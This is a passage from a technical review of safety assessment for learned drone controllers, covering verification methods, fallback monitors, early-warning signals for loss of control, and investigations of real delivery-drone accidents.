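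In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer other ships into the path of a ship with a collision-avoidance system. They discouraged abrupt turns to keep the encounters realistic. The agent could still find failures after they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. This would be valuable to a drone developer who retrains a policy often, but none of these tests involved a learned drone policy.

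### STPA-RL

*STPA-RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning (RL) to find loss scenarios, which an analyst otherwise has to work out by hand. The agent acts as the controller instead of choosing the disturbances. Analysts supply the hazards and unsafe control actions, and the agent earns a reward for each safe command and a penalty for each unsafe one. After training, the program runs the agent many times and records the steps that led to each hazard.

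The only case study is a set of sliding doors at the edge of a railway platform. The doors have four positions, the train can be stopped, ready to leave or moving, and an obstacle is either present or absent. The controller can send two commands, open and close, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the program found 38 loss scenarios. In one, the doors finish opening, the train becomes ready to leave, and the controller sends another open command instead of a close command.

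An analyst could check 48 combinations in an afternoon, so the case study does not show that the method would help with a drone, whose speed, tilt and height vary continuously. The paper also reports how often each hazard occurred and uses these figures to set priorities. For example, doors left open when the train was ready to leave made up 38% of the total. But these frequencies depend on how well this agent learned its task, so they do not predict how often a real door controller would make the same mistake. A drone tester could avoid this problem by running the policy that will fly.

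### Estimating how often a crash would happen

A developer can fix a failure once a search has found it, but an operator also needs to know how often such failures would happen. Sitorus and colleagues define the probability of failure as the expected share of failures when disturbances follow a stated probability model. Plain sampling estimates this directly by drawing disturbances from the model, simulating the flights and counting the failures, but it takes a very large number of flights when failures are rare.

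Suppose a drone crashes only if it meets a gust more than four standard deviations above the mean, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The probability is about 0.00003 per flight. In n flights with crash probability p, the relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(n × p)

If a controller crashes about once in 32,000 flights, a tester needs about 3.2 million simulated flights to observe 100 crashes, which is about how many it takes to estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10%. At two minutes per simulation, those flights would take 12 years on one computer.

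Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws gusts from a normal distribution with the same spread, but centred on the four-standard-deviation gust. About half of the simulated flights now crash. Each crash counts only as a small fraction of a crash, equal to the gust's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one:

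w(z) = exp(8 − 4z)

Here z is the strength of the gust in standard deviations above the mean. A crash at z = 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and one at z = 5, which is much rarer in real wind, has a weight of 0.000006. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of flights. About 225 of 450 flights crash, with an average weight of 0.000063, so the estimate is 225 × 0.000063 / 450, which is again about 0.00003. The relative error is still 10%, but the simulations take 15 hours instead of 12 years.

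This works only if the tester knows which conditions cause failures. Suppose the policy also crashes when the wind drops three or more standard deviations below the mean, perhaps because the drone keeps tilting to resist wind that has died down. That happens in 0.135% of flights, so the true crash rate is more than 40 times the estimate. But sampling centred on the strong gust would almost never produce such a lull, so the 450 flights would give no sign that the estimate was wrong. By the zero-failure rule, about 2,200 flights with wind drawn from the original distribution would have a 95% chance of including at least one such crash. A tester should therefore run some flights with that distribution and start the search from several different conditions.

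Real flights are harder to reweight than this example. If wind, sensor errors and delay change at every moment, the weight of a flight is the product of many ratios, and a few flights with large weights can dominate the estimate.

The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution, even when the simulator is perfect. If gusts at the delivery site vary 20% more than the tester assumed, the gust that causes the crash is only 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the crash rate rises from about 3 in 100,000 flights to 43 in 100,000. The tester could reweight the 450 flights for the new wind instead of repeating them.

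The realism of the simulated wind made little difference in Huang's hovering tests, but the tests compared winds of the same strength. In the gust example, the crash rate changes because strong gusts become more common. An operator would have to measure how often strong gusts occur along the actual route before relying on such an estimate.

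## Mathematical proofs and fallback controllers

Simulated flights only sample the conditions a drone might meet, so a rare failure can always lie between the samples. A mathematical proof covers every condition in a stated range at once. It has the form

for every start x₀ in S, every disturbance d in D and every time t up to T, x(t) is not in F

Here x(t) is the drone's state at time t (its position, velocity, tilt and rotation rates). S is a set of starting states, D contains every disturbance up to a stated size, and F is the set of failure states, such as those where the drone is inside a wall. The guarantee does not cover a drone that starts outside S or meets a gust outside D.

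In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared such a calculation with random testing. Their simulated rover drives in the dark, and its estimate of its own position gets steadily worse. They ran 10,000 simulations with random estimation errors from each starting state and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The random tests missed many starting states from which some sequence of errors leads to a collision, probably because random errors partly cancel out, while the dangerous sequences keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

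### The stopping height

A reachable set contains all the states a system can get to from given starting states under given disturbances. An analyst can compute it forwards from the drone's present state to check whether it touches an obstacle. The analyst can also work backwards from a crash to find every state from which the crash is unavoidable.

A vertical descent is simple enough to work backwards by hand. Suppose failure means reaching the ground while still descending. The drone descends at speed v, takes τ seconds to respond to a command, then brakes with all its thrust. If R is its thrust-to-weight ratio and g is gravity, the height it needs is

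h = vτ + v² / (2g(R − 1))

A drone descending at 3 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds falls 0.6 m before it starts to brake. With a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5, it needs another 0.9 m to stop, or 1.5 m in total. With a ratio of 1.2, the total is 2.9 m.

| Descent speed | Height needed, ratio 1.5 | Height needed, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.9 m |
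| 4 m/s | 2.4 m | 4.9 m |

Below these heights, no policy can stop the drone in time. When a tester orders an abort at 2 m and the drone is descending at 3 m/s, it will crash under any policy if its thrust-to-weight ratio is 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5 it has room to stop, so a crash would be a policy failure.

The boundary depends on the assumptions about contact speed and wind. If contact at up to 1.5 m/s is acceptable, as in the landings by Angelis and colleagues, the heights for a 3 m/s descent fall to 1.3 m and 2.3 m. If instead a downdraft pushes with a tenth of the drone's weight from the start of the delay, they rise to 1.9 m and 5.8 m. The increase is larger for the weaker drone because the downdraft uses up half of its spare thrust.

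Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the method used by Lin and colleagues, does the same calculation for motions too complicated to solve by hand. It gives each state x a value:

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest l(x(t)) up to time T

The function l measures how far the drone is from failure, and is zero or negative once it has failed. V is therefore the smallest value l reaches under the best possible control and the worst-case disturbances. In the landing example, a drone at 2 m descending at 3 m/s has a V of +0.5 m with a ratio of 1.5 and −0.9 m with a ratio of 1.2. The safe flight envelope is computed as the set of all states where V is positive.

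An analyst can also fix the controller and let only the disturbances vary, which gives a smaller safe set specific to that policy. If a state is safe under the best possible controller but unsafe under the policy, the policy has a weakness that training could remove. Comparing the two sets could explain a crash near the edge of the envelope more completely than flying a reference controller, which shows only that one other controller would have avoided the crash.

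The obstacle is the amount of computing, because the method stores V at every point of a grid. For a system with three state variables, Lin and colleagues used 101 values of each, about a million points, and solved the problem in two seconds or less on a graphics card. At the same resolution, a drone model with six state variables needs about a trillion points, and a full model with twelve needs about 10²⁴.

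### Pushing bounds through a network

Larger models require a method that takes less computation, which replaces the grid with simple shapes such as boxes. The program starts with a box that contains every possible state of the drone and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the command. It combines that range with the equations of motion to get a box that must contain the drone's state one time step later, then repeats the process.

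The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often much wider than necessary. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0. A program that tracks only ranges doesn't record that the two neurons are always equal, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1.

Each step then starts from the previous step's overestimate. If every step made the box 10% wider than necessary, it would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Lin and colleagues measured this effect by comparing their own method with NNV 2.0, a popular program that propagates shapes, on a rover steered by a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for half a second of driving and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Both methods are designed never to label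 an unsafe state as safe, so at least two-thirds of the states that NNV could not prove safe for 2.5 seconds were safe.

One remedy is to cut the box into pieces and bound each separately. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, reduce the number of pieces with a tighter bound on each output f of the network:

f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(c)δ + (L/6)‖δ‖³

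Here c is the centre of the piece and δ is the displacement from it. The program computes the network's slope and curvature at c, and L limits how fast the curvature can change away from c. Halving the width of a piece cuts the last term, which covers the unknown part, to an eighth. In an earlier bound that used only the slope, halving the width cut the corresponding term to a quarter.

The test used a six-state drone model and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to steer past two spheres. The new bound needed about 120,000 pieces instead of 908,000, and the calculation took 109 seconds instead of 320. At a finer tolerance it still needed far fewer pieces, but each piece took longer to compute, so the total time barely changed (531 seconds compared with 555). The calculations covered one second of flight and assumed no wind and instant changes in tilt. A real drone takes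 about 0.2 seconds to tilt steeply, which is about a fifth of the flight time covered.

### The gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried to apply existing verification tools to a new aircraft. Their simulated drone is a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and a neural network chooses the shift every half second to make the glider follow a sloping line. The model's six states are two velocities, two position coordinates, the pitch angle and its rate of change. The network is tiny, with hidden layers of six, four and one neurons.

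The researchers wanted to prove that, from any start, the glider would eventually stay close to the line. Neither of their tools could express this, because Marabou analyses a network without the equations of motion and CORA follows the motion only for a fixed time. The researchers therefore split the task in two.

Marabou computed how far above the line the glider had to be before the network was certain to command it to pitch down. The distance was 46 units for the ordinary network and 27 to 30 after extra training meant to make it more robust. Below the line, the distance was 42 units for every network. The horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42, so the guarantee starts roughly as far from the line as the glider ever travelled. Kessler and colleagues call a band this wide useless in practice.

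CORA had to compute the glider's reachable sets over 20 seconds of flight, and these tended to grow exponentially until the program crashed. To prevent this, the researchers simplified the aerodynamics, used time steps of 0.01 seconds and split the range of starting heights into slices. Some runs still took over eight hours. A network trained against worst-case input errors provably finished within 2 units of the line, while the ordinary network's reachable set did not fit inside that band. The ordinary network might still finish within the band, because its reachable set may have been too loose.

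The successful proof covers only a range of starting heights. The other five variables started at exact values, because giving several of them a range made the sets grow too large. The proof therefore doesn't cover a glider released slightly faster or with its nose slightly higher. The model also leaves out turbulence and limits motion to two dimensions, although the application is a glider that drifts on the wind.

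### Proofs for quadrotors

An older approach looks for a Lyapunov function instead of following the drone step by step. This function is a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target and decreases as the drone moves anywhere else in some region. A drone that starts inside a closed level surface of the function in that region can never leave it, so the guarantee has no time limit.

*Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) applies this to a twelve-state model of a 1.5 kg drone. A conventional controller flies the drone, and an RL policy with five hidden layers of 64 neurons adds corrections. The proof relies on only one property of the network, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. It covers any network with a constant below 1.2613. The trained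 network's constant was 3.15, so Gu and Kumar multiplied its final layer by 0.4. This made the proof apply, but it also made the policy's corrections 60% smaller than they were after training.

The certified region extends at most 1.9 m from the target along each axis and 14 degrees in tilt. A steady wind force above about a quarter of the drone's weight would require a steeper tilt. The proof therefore covers gentle flight near a hover, but not the part of the flight envelope where learned policies tend to crash.

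The proof also depends on an assumption that the drone model does not meet. Gu and Kumar allow thrust to differ from the command by up to 5%, and assume that such errors leave the hovering point unchanged. But a drone that commands thrust equal to its weight and gets 5% less accelerates downward at about 0.5 m/s². In training, they drew a new thrust error at every time step, so the errors averaged out, whereas a draining battery causes a lasting loss of thrust.

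Newer work has similar limits. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves that flight paths of a ten-state quadrotor converge towards each other within a region. Some test flights left that region and the controller brought them back, but the proof did not guarantee their return. A benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a twelve-state quadrotor and requires a proof over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The starting positions and velocities vary, but the drone always starts exactly level and without rotation, so the benchmark does not cover a drone that a gust has just tilted.

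| Study | States in the model | Hidden layers of the network | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Kumar | 12 | Five of 64 neurons | Return to a hover from nearby, gently tilted states |
| Kessler and colleagues | 6 | 6, 4 and 1 neurons | Position after 20 seconds, for a range of starting heights |
| *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* | 10 | Two of 32 neurons | Convergence of flight paths inside a region |
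| Entesari and Fazlyab | 6 | Two of 32 neurons | All states reachable within one second |

### Camera images

An analyst can write down a range for each input to the networks in that table, such as height or speed, but no one can write down the set of all images that show a child on a doorstep. A colour image of just 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers do not form a recognisable picture.

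Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the camera with a limit on its errors. In their example, a full-size aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a network estimates its sideways offset and heading from images, and a short formula turns the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then checked whether the aircraft would stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds under the worst errors the limits allowed. The proof succeeded with limits that covered 99.68% of the measured errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, it failed for the original steering formula but succeeded for versions with different settings, so the analysis also helped to choose a better controller.

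About one image in 300 still falls outside the limits, or roughly one every 30 seconds at ten images a second. One bad estimate doesn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but it means the proof no longer covers the drive. The 99.68% figure also comes from sampling. The method needs a separate position estimate too, and a policy that maps images directly to motor commands doesn't produce one.

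A monitor can instead check the camera's output during the flight. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built one for aircraft approaching a runway of known size, described in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. A network marks the runway's four corners, which gives eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for checking. If no combination of position and orientation fits all four corners, the monitor rejects the image. When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m, the faulty cases were clearly distinguishable from the normal ones.

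The check fails when all the corners are wrong in the same way. For example, if a drone's network detected a similar pad in the neighbour's garden, all four corners would fit perfectly and the monitor would accept them.

### How a fallback controller works

Since proofs about networks are so limited, many engineers restrict what the policy can do instead of trying to prove it safe. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which the policy flies the drone as long as its commands pass a monitor's safety check. Otherwise, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it originally let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

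*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to complete the policy's task. For example, a policy might fly between trees to a doorstep while the fallback can only brake and hover, which makes the fallback much easier to analyse. The fallback should also differ from the policy in design, because a second copy of the same network would make the same mistake.

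Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule. The monitor can accept a command only if the fallback can recover from every state the drone could reach before the next check. In the landing example, a drone with a ratio of 1.5 descending at 3 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone may fall another 0.3 m before the switch, and if the height sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, the monitor has to act at 2.0 m.

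That is still too late for a cautious fallback. Suppose the fallback never uses more than 80% of maximum thrust, so that the motors can still speed up to steer. Its effective thrust-to-weight ratio is then 1.2, it needs 2.9 m to stop, and the switch has to happen at 3.4 m. If the designer used the aircraft's physical limit instead of the fallback's limit, the fallback would take over too late to save the drone. The rule must also count a soft touchdown as safe, or the monitor would never let the drone land.

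Lin and colleagues used the same logic for their rover, which can correct its position by turning on its headlights, though this uses a lot of energy. They computed the last moment the rover could turn on the lights and still be safe. That moment came slightly earlier for a network that imitates a conventional controller than for the controller itself. Part of the difference comes from errors in the imitation and part from loose bounds on the network.

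### Flights through a canyon

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone with such a monitor. The drone, a Crazyflie, flew between two model canyon walls that were closer together at one end. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone around, most strongly at the narrow end.

The monitor used a linear model with six states, three for position and three for velocity. For each command from the policy, it computed a set that should contain every position and velocity the drone could reach over the next few time steps. The set was a zonotope, a many-sided shape with matching opposite faces. The monitor accepted the command if the set touched no obstacle and the drone could return to its present state from anywhere in the set. Otherwise it used the command from a linear quadratic regulator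 (LQR), a conventional controller whose corrections are proportional to the errors in position and velocity.

The size of the set depends on the assumed disturbance. One version of the monitor always assumed the worst disturbance expected anywhere, while the other learned from recent measurements how strong the next disturbances would be. The drone flew five times with each. Averaged over the parts of the canyon that the drone visited, the monitor accepted 25% of the policy's commands with the worst-case assumption and 63% with the learned one, and reverted to the LQR for the rest.

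This also matters for training. The policy learned while it flew, but skipped its update whenever the monitor replaced its command. With the worst-case assumption, it learned least in the narrow part of the canyon, where it most needed practice.

The method accepts more commands but gives a weaker guarantee. The learned limits are the predicted average plus or minus three standard deviations. Even if disturbances follow a normal distribution and the prediction is exact, each component of the disturbance will exceed its limits about once in 370 time steps, or about every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps a second. The researchers also say the method does not cover someone suddenly pushing the drone. They designed the LQR for a drone without disturbances and did not prove that it could recover from every state in which it might take over.

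The flights were also gentle. The target moved 5 cm at a time inside the canyon, at least 10 seconds apart, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The linear model suits such flights because it treats sideways acceleration as proportional to the tilt angle, which underestimates the acceleration by about 1% at 10 degrees and 25% at 48 degrees. Widening the disturbance limits would cover the error, but the reachable sets would grow and the monitor would reject more commands. The policy was trained to copy the LQR, so the experiment does not show how often a monitor would interrupt a policy that flies more aggressively than its fallback.

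### Late and unnecessary switches

Switching to the fallback controller late can be worse than not switching at all if the drone is already in a state the fallback was not designed to handle. For example, a controller built to hover may respond badly if the drone is tilted by 60 degrees and still rotating. Both controllers also depend on the same battery and motors, so switching cannot help once the drone lacks the thrust to recover. Switching earlier would leave more room to recover, and researchers are studying whether rotor data can give early warning of a loss of control.

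The monitor and the learned policy usually share sensors as well. Unlike the supervisor in Lee's forest flights, a monitor on a delivery drone has only the drone's own estimates. If the camera misses a cable, the monitor will approve a path straight through it.

Switching to the fallback unnecessarily can also be dangerous, because a drone that hovers beside a wall drains its battery and one that lands at once may come down on a road. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the fallback shares limited information with the policy to reduce needless switches.

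The monitor's false alarm rate has to be extremely low because it checks so often. At 50 checks a second, it makes 6,000 checks in a two-minute flight. If each check has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, false alarms will interrupt about 6% of flights. Waiting for ten alarms in a row would prevent nearly all of these interruptions, but it adds about 0.2 seconds of delay. The drone descending at 3 m/s would lose another 0.6 m of height in that time, as much as it already loses to its slow response.

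## Recorded losses of control, drone accidents and official requirements

A fallback controller can save a drone only if its monitor detects the danger early enough. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have looked for an early sign of danger in recordings of real quadrotors losing control. Accident records show other dangers, including motors that stop in mid-air without warning.

### Quadrotors driven out of control

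Van Beers and colleagues (2026) analysed 91 losses of control on four quadrotors weighing between 56 and 510 grams. They counted control as lost once the drone had rolled or pitched past 90 degrees. In 83 cases, the drone spun on the spot at up to 2,000 degrees per second. Motors take a moment to respond, so each correction acted after the drone had turned to a new heading. At 2,000 degrees per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds would let the drone turn another 40 degrees. The misdirected corrections made the drone wobble more and more until it crashed.

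Drones seldom spin this fast in ordinary flight, but the manoeuvre reliably makes the controller unstable, so it is useful for testing a warning system. The other eight events were flyaways, in which the rotor speeds oscillate violently and the drone climbs out of control. Four happened indoors to an autonomous drone in the wind from a large fan, and four happened outdoors to a piloted drone whose frame vibrated in parts of its flight envelope. The piloted drone had a thrust-to-weight ratio above 11, nearly five times the average for the real quadrotors in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so a lack of thrust does not explain its flyaways.

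### A warning in the rotor speeds

The warning method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. In the simplest model, a disturbance x shrinks by the same factor between one measurement and the next:

x[k] = a × x[k − 1] + noise

At 500 measurements a second, a disturbance halves in 2 milliseconds if a is 0.5, in 13 milliseconds if a is 0.9, and in 138 milliseconds if a is 0.99. If a is 1, the disturbance never dies out. In this model, a equals the correlation between successive measurements, so a monitor can use that correlation, without a model of the aircraft, to estimate how quickly the drone recovers.

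The monitor uses rotor speeds because they respond directly to the controller's commands. It combines the four speeds into the three differences that roll, pitch and turn the drone, then subtracts a short moving average to remove slow changes. It calculates the correlation over about the last tenth of a second and compares recent values with those from normal flights and those expected just before a loss of control.

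The monitor estimates the time remaining by making this comparison over three periods, which on one drone were the last 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The shortest period fills with abnormal values first and triggers the first alarm. The time between the first and second alarms indicates how fast the drone is deteriorating, and the monitor uses it to predict the third alarm, which stands for loss of control. The monitor predicted loss of control up to 0.9 seconds ahead, with an average of about 0.44 seconds on the smallest drone.

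On average, the alarm on the 265-gram drone went off before the tilt exceeded 40 degrees. The drone routinely tilted more than 70 degrees in normal aggressive flight, so an alarm based on tilt alone would have been either late or often wrong.

### False alarms and sudden events

The table gives the results for each drone.

| Drone | Losses of control detected in advance | Other flights with a false alarm |
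|---|---|---|
| 56 g | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| 265 g | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| 480 g | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 510 g | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

In the one missed detection, the alarm came before the dangerous spin began. Four neural networks from an earlier study gave between 6 and 32 premature alarms on the same 49 flights.

False alarms occurred in 5 of the 31 flights without a loss of control, or about one in six. At that rate, a company making 6,000 deliveries a day would have nearly 1,000 needless interruptions daily. Ordinary deliveries would probably cause fewer, since many of the 31 flights included hard manoeuvres. The false alarm on the 480-gram drone followed rotor oscillations that often lead to flyaways, so a pilot might have welcomed it.

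Van Beers and colleagues say they applied the 265-gram drone's settings to the two larger drones without adjustment, but they used each drone's own normal flights as a reference and changed two of the time windows for the 510-gram drone. The monitor still detected all eight flyaways, which is good evidence that the signal is not specific to one aircraft. The predicted times transferred less well, with average errors of about 3.1 seconds on the 480-gram drone and 0.7 seconds on the 510-gram drone.

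The method cannot predict a collision, because a drone flying steadily towards an unseen wall is under good control until impact. The researchers also exclude sudden component failures, which cause no gradual decline to measure.

Even a correct warning may come too late near the ground. A drone descending at 3 m/s drops 1.3 m in 0.44 seconds, before any recovery begins. The researchers argue that this is enough time for a correction because the controller runs thousands of times a second. However, they have tested the monitor only on recorded flights and have not yet connected it to a controller that prevents the crash.

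### Damage hidden by good flying

A drone can follow its path almost perfectly while it gets closer to losing control. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Early warning signals for loss of control* by damaging the tips of an autonomous quadrotor's propeller blades. At 10% damage, the quadrotor still flew much like an undamaged one. It occasionally had flyaways at 15% damage in demanding conditions, and consistently had them at about 30%.

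The correlation signal rose with damage over 247 flights. At 10% damage, a randomly chosen reading from a damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. At 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time. One reading is therefore weak evidence of damage, but a steady rise over many flights could prompt an operator to inspect the aircraft, even at 10% damage, where a success rate would have given no warning.

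Damage to the rear rotors also raised the signal more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sat towards the back. But the method does not measure how much margin remains before the drone loses control. It also needs a reference reading from the undamaged drone, so a drone that is already close to instability when new might lose control before the signal changes noticeably.

### What learned policies would have to show

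Both studies tested only conventional controllers, which usually respond in similar ways to similar states and so tend to become unstable gradually. An RL policy's output can change sharply between neighbouring states, and the drone might then go from steady flight to a crash with little slowing down in between. To find out whether the warning works for RL policies, researchers would have to fly them into loss of control on real aircraft and check whether the correlation rises first.

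The false alarm rate could also differ. Some learned controllers command abrupt changes even in successful flights, as Agile did in FlightBench's forest, and this would alter the normal readings. The developer would need new reference flights after each retraining.

### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut down their own motors in the air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that take off vertically and cruise like aeroplanes. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, the first had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when its motors stopped at 217 feet (66 m). The second drone's motors stopped four minutes later at 183 feet (56 m).

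The drones measured their height with lidar, which times pulses of light reflected from the ground. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), newly installed software gave an incorrect altitude reading, which led the drones to register a landing (DroneDJ, *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground*, 2025). The software then cut the motors, as it would after a real landing.

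Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Claims Journal describes light rain and says that, according to NTSB documents, the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's record WPR25LA063, summarised in *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. It lists the weather only as visual conditions, a category based on visibility and cloud that can include light rain, so it does not settle whether it rained. The software update is therefore better established as a cause than the rain.

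The previous model, the MK27, had a further safeguard called squat switches, two metal prongs under the aircraft that were pushed in when it touched the ground. Claims Journal reports that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, which drops parcels from about 13 feet instead of landing in gardens. Three people familiar with the crashes said the switches might have prevented them.

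The value of such a vote depends on how the sensors fail. If each of the three sensors falsely indicates the ground on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will be wrong on about three flights in a million. But if the lidar is always wrong in rain, one faulty switch is enough to falsely signal a landing, which happens on about one rainy flight in 500. That is still far better than a shutdown on every rainy flight.

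Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accident. It said it had found other ways to do what the switches did, and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor. The objection has some force because contact sensors can also fail, as they did on the Mars Polar Lander, where sensors in the feet produced a false touchdown signal. But a switch that stays open in the air would have contradicted the lidar reading, whatever caused the lidar's error. Amazon says the MK30 now uses several sensor inputs to prevent a repeat, but it has declined to explain how they work, so outsiders cannot judge whether one fault could still corrupt all of them.

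Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 but told GeekWire that the crashes were not the main reason. The company had also found that dust in Arizona could disturb the drones' altitude readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

No source reports that an RL policy flew these drones or decided to stop the motors. The accident is still relevant to learned controllers because a drone flown by a perfect policy would also crash if separate software cut its motors. Earlier flights were also poor evidence about the new software, as earlier tests of a policy are once it has been retrained. If rain caused the false readings, no number of dry flights would have revealed the fault. In Amazon's favour, the fault appeared at a test range while the company was testing the upgrade.

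### Later delivery accidents

The opposite error occurred in a test two months later, when the drone's motors restarted after it had reached the ground. On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", an unplanned descent to a clear spot. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unintended climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

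The sky was clear, the wind was 6 knots, and Amazon reported no mechanical fault. The NTSB attributed the accident to a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Because the test combined a threat from above with an obstacle below, it could reveal a failure that separate tests of each might have missed.

Accidents have also happened in commercial service. In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same temporary crane on their route in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. FLYING reports that the first drone's last known height was about 200 feet, its planned altitude, and that the crane's boom could extend to about 300 feet.

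On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable while climbing from a garden in Waco, Texas, then made a safe contingency landing. In February 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing minor damage and a small grass fire, according to the OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026).

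Another accident involving a cable happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. In Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, the customer says that the drone dropped the parcel and then hit a wire above it as it climbed. The drone lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. Mint and *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) both report that the FAA has opened an investigation. In both cable accidents the drone had already delivered its parcel, so a test that ended when the parcel reached the ground would have counted both flights as successes.

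These accidents do not show that the MK30 crashes often. Amazon says it makes nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, so one crash in every 10,000 flights would mean about four crashes a week. News reports describe far fewer, although minor failures may never become public.

### Learned policies in the accident records

None of these accident records identifies a learned flight policy. The OECD entry classifies the MK30 as an AI system because it delivers parcels autonomously, but conventional software can do that too. The NTSB's February 2025 report lists the pilot's licences, the number of motors and the cloud cover, but has no entry for the type of control software. One finding appears under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the drone itself detected the other aircraft and descended. A record in this format might not show that a learned policy had caused an accident.

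The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* concerns a Matternet M2 quadrotor that crashed in Zurich on 9 May 2019 after delivering blood samples. The drone ran a modified version of ArduCopter, a conventional open-source autopilot. Strong vibrations began when the drone reached 12.5 m/s, and its pitch swung repeatedly past the 20-degree limit. Two seconds later, readings from one of its three motion sensors began to diverge from those of the other two.

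The autopilot ran only two estimates of the drone's motion, so it could detect a disagreement but not identify which estimate was wrong. A safety system then stopped the motors and released a parachute, but the parachute's rope broke and the drone hit the forest floor near a group of children. Nobody was hurt. A test flight that morning had not exceeded 8 m/s, well below the speed at which the vibrations began. The wind was far below the drone's stated wind limit of 8 m/s.

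Vibration was also implicated in a case recorded by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). In March 2025, one of 540 drones in a display over Durham climbed to 196 m, where its motors cut out automatically. This stopped it from flying further away, but it still landed 50 m outside the area kept clear for the display. The operator and manufacturers agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height.

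Learned policies do not appear in these records, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe, because it may just mean that few commercial drones use them.

### Requirements for drone operations

European authorities assess many higher-risk drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator states where the drone will fly, how many people are below, what other aircraft may be nearby and what weather the drone can handle. The result is one of six assurance levels. In version 2.5, published in 2024, each level corresponds to a target rate for losing control of the operation, meaning a situation that normal and contingency procedures can no longer handle. The last column shows how much flying is needed to demonstrate each rate by testing alone, calculated with the zero-failure rule.

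| Level | Target rate per flight hour | Flight hours needed without a loss |
|---|---|---|
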